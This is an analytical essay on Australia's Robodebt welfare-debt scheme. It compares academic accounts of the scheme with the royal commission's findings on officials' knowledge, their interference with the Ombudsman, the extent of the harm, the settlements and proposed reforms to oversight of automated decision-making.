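The first is data governance, which covers information from its collection to its use in a decision. The editors draw a general lesson from the study, that AI projects need proper governance practices. Robodebt fits this heading well because the department used annual tax data where it needed fortnightly figures.

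On human oversight, the editors want reviewers to look for unknown harms as well as familiar ones such as bias, and they cite the study as an example. The study fits this point less well, because the department had noted in its own 2014 planning memo that averaging raised debts. The main problem was that nobody acted on a known fault.

The editors come closest to the paper's questions when they discuss societal well-being and ask where harm comes from, what sustains it and what limits it. They also write that there is typically "no intent" behind the best-known cases of severe harm from AI. Other scholars dispute that this was true of Robodebt.

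The editors define AI as a system's ability to "identify, interpret, make inferences, and learn from data", but Robodebt did not learn from data. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, writes that dividing annual income by 26 "scarcely qualifies as an algorithm". Carney thinks even calling the scheme automated decision-making is a stretch, but accepts the label because software raised the debts without a human decision-maker. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term in the same way, so Robodebt is a fair case for their paper, though a weaker example for an editorial about systems that learn.

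Most of the paper's mechanisms do not depend on this difference. Tunnel vision, the exclusion of outside experts, the reversed onus of proof and the growing difficulty of admitting a mistake all came from the way the government used the software. They could arise just as easily around a machine-learning model. Oversight and testing would be harder with such a model, though. An officer with a set of payslips could redo Robodebt's arithmetic, but a machine-learning model may have no simple calculation to redo. If the model keeps learning from new data, passing a test at launch is also weaker evidence of how it will behave a year later.

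The scheme's end depended more on its simplicity. Lawyers could explain the flaw in a sentence, and the law clearly forbade the result. Carney imagines two other schemes, one identical to Robodebt but lawful, and one that uses machine learning or a large language model and has the same political appeal. He doubts that either would have ended without a change of government under the rules in force before the recent reforms. If he is right, Robodebt was unusually easy to discredit in court, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' "generalisable mechanisms" are more likely to apply to how other programmes start and survive than to how they end.

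### Was the harm unintended?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues place their paper in the research on "unintended consequences". Whiteford, writing a few months before the paper came out, argues that Robodebt was intentional. Most policy failures that scholars study are failures of implementation, such as late projects, cost overruns and results that fall short of the aim. Robodebt's fault was in the policy itself, whose aim the Social Security Act did not allow, and Whiteford suggests calling it "policy malfeasance".

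Much of his evidence concerns what officials did after the launch. On 1 March 2017 the Minister for Human Services received a briefing that 33% of Robodebt debts "were changed to $0 on review/reassessment". Lawyers for the class action later counted 76 tribunal decisions that the department had lost and not appealed. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its rulings.

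The department also avoided a ruling in court. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged a former student's debt of more than A$3,700. Within a week the debt fell to about A$600, and at the first hearing Centrelink accepted the income she had originally declared, which left no debt for the court to rule on. In the *Amato* case that followed, Centrelink finally obtained records from Amato's employers and cut her debt from just over A$3,200 to A$1.48. A freedom of information request showed that Centrelink had underpaid her by A$480.

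This is good evidence that by 2019, and probably well before, officials expected to lose. It is weaker evidence of what they believed in 2015, when the government approved the scheme. For that period, Whiteford relies on how obvious the error was. In 2018, the pay of 51% of casual employees varied from one pay period to the next, and since the 1980s governments had designed the benefit rules to encourage part-time work. The department that ran those rules had every reason to know that many recipients' earnings went up and down.

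In her 2024 law article *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies Systems Intentionality, a model of corporate fault that Australia's High Court endorsed that year. On this model, the systems an organisation actually runs reveal what it intends and knows, so Bant can avoid the question of what particular people believed. Automation doesn't change this, just as a cook who uses a food processor for one step of a recipe still intends to make the dish.

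Bant argues that the scheme's core method, income averaging, was certain to produce false debts because many welfare recipients were bound to have unstable earnings. On her model, the government as an organisation therefore knew that it would produce them. She also points to other features of the scheme, including the penalty for not responding, the seizure of tax refunds, the removal of a six-year limit on recovering old debts, and the tribunal losses that the department did not appeal. In her view, these features worked together to raise revenue, which required many people to be unable or unwilling to dispute their alleged debts. She concludes that the scheme showed serious recklessness and, arguably, a predatory purpose.

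Bant's argument about false debts is strong, but her argument about purpose is less secure, because officials who sincerely believed the debts were real might also have wanted penalties and access to tax refunds. She presents the exercise as a thought experiment because the model was made for corporations.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could reply that "unintended" refers only to effects that were not the programme's goal, such as the distress. Bad intentions also do not explain how such a flawed plan got past two departments and a Cabinet committee. Whiteford takes the failure of so many checks as a sign of malfeasance, but organisational limits can explain much of it without assuming that as many people acted in bad faith. Whiteford himself writes that those responsible acted within a "layered context" of precedents, procedures and political pressures. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' account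 also leaves room for deliberate conduct.

This reply works better for 2015 than for later years. By March 2017 the minister had the 33% figure. Whiteford also cites a report that Centrelink had begun tweeting the number of Lifeline, a crisis and suicide prevention service, that January. A harm is no longer "unintended" once an organisation knows about it and carries on causing it, even if nobody wants it, so "foreseen and accepted" would be more accurate for most of the scheme's life. The paper's own explanation of why the scheme survived supports this description, because raising revenue and avoiding political embarrassment are reasons for choosing to continue.

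### What the royal commission changed

When the paper came out in 2021, it was still unclear what officials had known about the law. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement that June, thought it would be much harder to prove that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful than to prove that they should have known averaging was unreliable.

The royal commission reported in July 2023, drawing on far more evidence than the 2022 study. According to Bant, Commissioner Catherine Holmes found enough evidence of individual wrongdoing, including "dishonesty and collusion", to warrant civil action or, in some cases, criminal prosecution. A sealed chapter names the people she referred for further investigation.

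The commission's account of political incentives is more specific than the paper's "tunnel vision". Senior public servants had failed to pass on legal advice that made the scheme's problems clear. Holmes attributed this failure to pressure from the government and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began, to deliver the expected savings. Morrison testified that he found the failure "distressing", and he has rejected any allegation of knowing misconduct.

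A former head of the department told the commission that she had shown a "lack of curiosity" about whether the scheme was lawful. The concept of organisational limits can include this lapse, but makes it sound more innocent than it may have been. Carney quotes a better description from the social theorist Robert van Krieken, who writes of "systemic, wilful ignorance" in the relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics.

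The commission's findings about the Ombudsman change the account more seriously. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on the Ombudsman's 2017 report as independent evidence in their teaching case. Clarke and colleagues quote the commission's finding that senior executives in two departments "engaged in behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". The commission also found that the Ombudsman's office could reasonably be perceived to have let the department influence the report's contents. Later accounts agree with the report's basic description of averaging, but its failure to question the scheme's legality, which could pass for caution in 2021, now looks partly like the result of the department's interference.

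The commission's evidence shows that the tribunal began ruling for recipients early, with ten decisions against the department before March 2017. Carney says that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. He and Bant regard the department's refusal to appeal as a way of keeping the rulings out of public view. On their reading, the department failed to learn from complaints and also made it harder for anyone else to learn from them.

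The commission mostly confirmed the paper's account of the extent of the harm. It counted 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, more than the 433,000 people in the court proceedings, although the total value was almost the same. The department sent 305,977 of the debts to private collectors, who appear to have recovered only about 11% of the money. The commission's report also discusses three suicides. News reports have often repeated that more than 2,000 people died after receiving a notice between July 2016 and October 2018, but that figure covers deaths from every cause and cannot show how many were related to the scheme.

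An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Four public servants were sanctioned, including one who had already retired. The agency heads responsible for multiple breaches received no sanctions because they no longer held those positions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to pursue the royal commission's referrals, then reversed its decision. In 2026 it published a report on six people involved in the scheme.

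The government's costs have also risen since Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described the scheme as a financial failure. In 2025 the government settled an appeal over the inadequacy of the first settlement, agreeing to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original A$112 million. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the full cost of the second settlement at A$548.5 million and the total for both at A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts.

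### Measuring the distress

Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) was an attempt to measure recipients' distress more widely than the public documents used in the paper allowed. The think tank's researchers collected statements from 877 people who had received debt notices. They used software and a standard list of positive and negative terms to score the wording from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive).

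Most scores fell between 0.001 and 0.01. Nearly half the respondents described significantly raised stress, often with anger, and many mentioned depression or other mood disorders. Unemployed people responded more negatively than employed people. The researchers call this "distress amplification" and suggest that an unjust debt is harder to bear for someone already short of money.

This is useful support for the paper, but it does not show how common severe distress was. Per Capita does not explain in its published summary how it found the 877 people, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most willing to respond. The software measured people's language, which is an indirect guide to their mental health, and almost anyone describing an unexpected debt will use negative words. Unemployed people may also have been more distressed before the letter arrived.

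Another of the study's results is weaker than Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest. They report that people who received notices in the later years knew less about how to appeal than earlier recipients, and they call the difference statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.077. This means that if the two groups were really the same, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

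### Rival explanations

Clarke and colleagues offer the account closest to the paper's. They use socio-technical theory, which treats a computer system as a combination of technology, tasks, people and organisational structure. They extend it to people outside the agency, including "usees", who are affected by a system without using it, such as the children of a welfare recipient. They argue that the project was bound to fail because the wish to cut costs led to a narrowly technical view of it. They add that while the department was planning far more reviews, the government appears to have been making it cut staff, so fewer people worked in call centres and at service counters than before the launch.

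Both accounts cover much more than the software. Clarke and colleagues have better evidence because they could use the royal commission's findings, while Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain more clearly why the scheme lasted after its faults became public. Whiteford's objection also does more damage to the socio-technical account, because better design could not have made averaging lawful. Clarke and colleagues partly meet this objection by listing the dominance of political desires over rational management among the key problems.

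Carney puts more weight on the structure of government. He draws on Jacob Priergaard, who identifies three institutional causes of Robodebt: the budget process, the division between the department that makes welfare policy and the one that delivers it, and the system for enforcing welfare rules. Whiteford gives an example of how the budget process could encourage such a scheme. The 2015 budget included a new computer system for Centrelink, which went on to cost more than A$1 billion, and required the social services departments to offset the cost from their existing resources. Whiteford thinks Robodebt was arguably part of how they paid for it. If so, the department had its own financial reason to want the scheme, apart from its ministers' promises.

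A structural account explains why something like Robodebt could happen again under different ministers and managers, but it explains less well why the scheme happened when it did. Centrelink had been delivering other departments' policies since 1997, and data matching with the tax office was older still, but neither had caused harm on this scale before. The paper partly explains the timing by describing how the government started the scheme, including the campaign against welfare fraud and the removal of officers' checks.

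The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recommend stronger governance within programmes. Carney accepts that recent reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct a wrong decision, and a new Administrative Review Tribunal can now refer systemic problems to department heads. But he argues that these changes leave the imbalance of power between government and welfare recipients largely unchanged. The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for regulating such decisions in federal agencies, but Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic.
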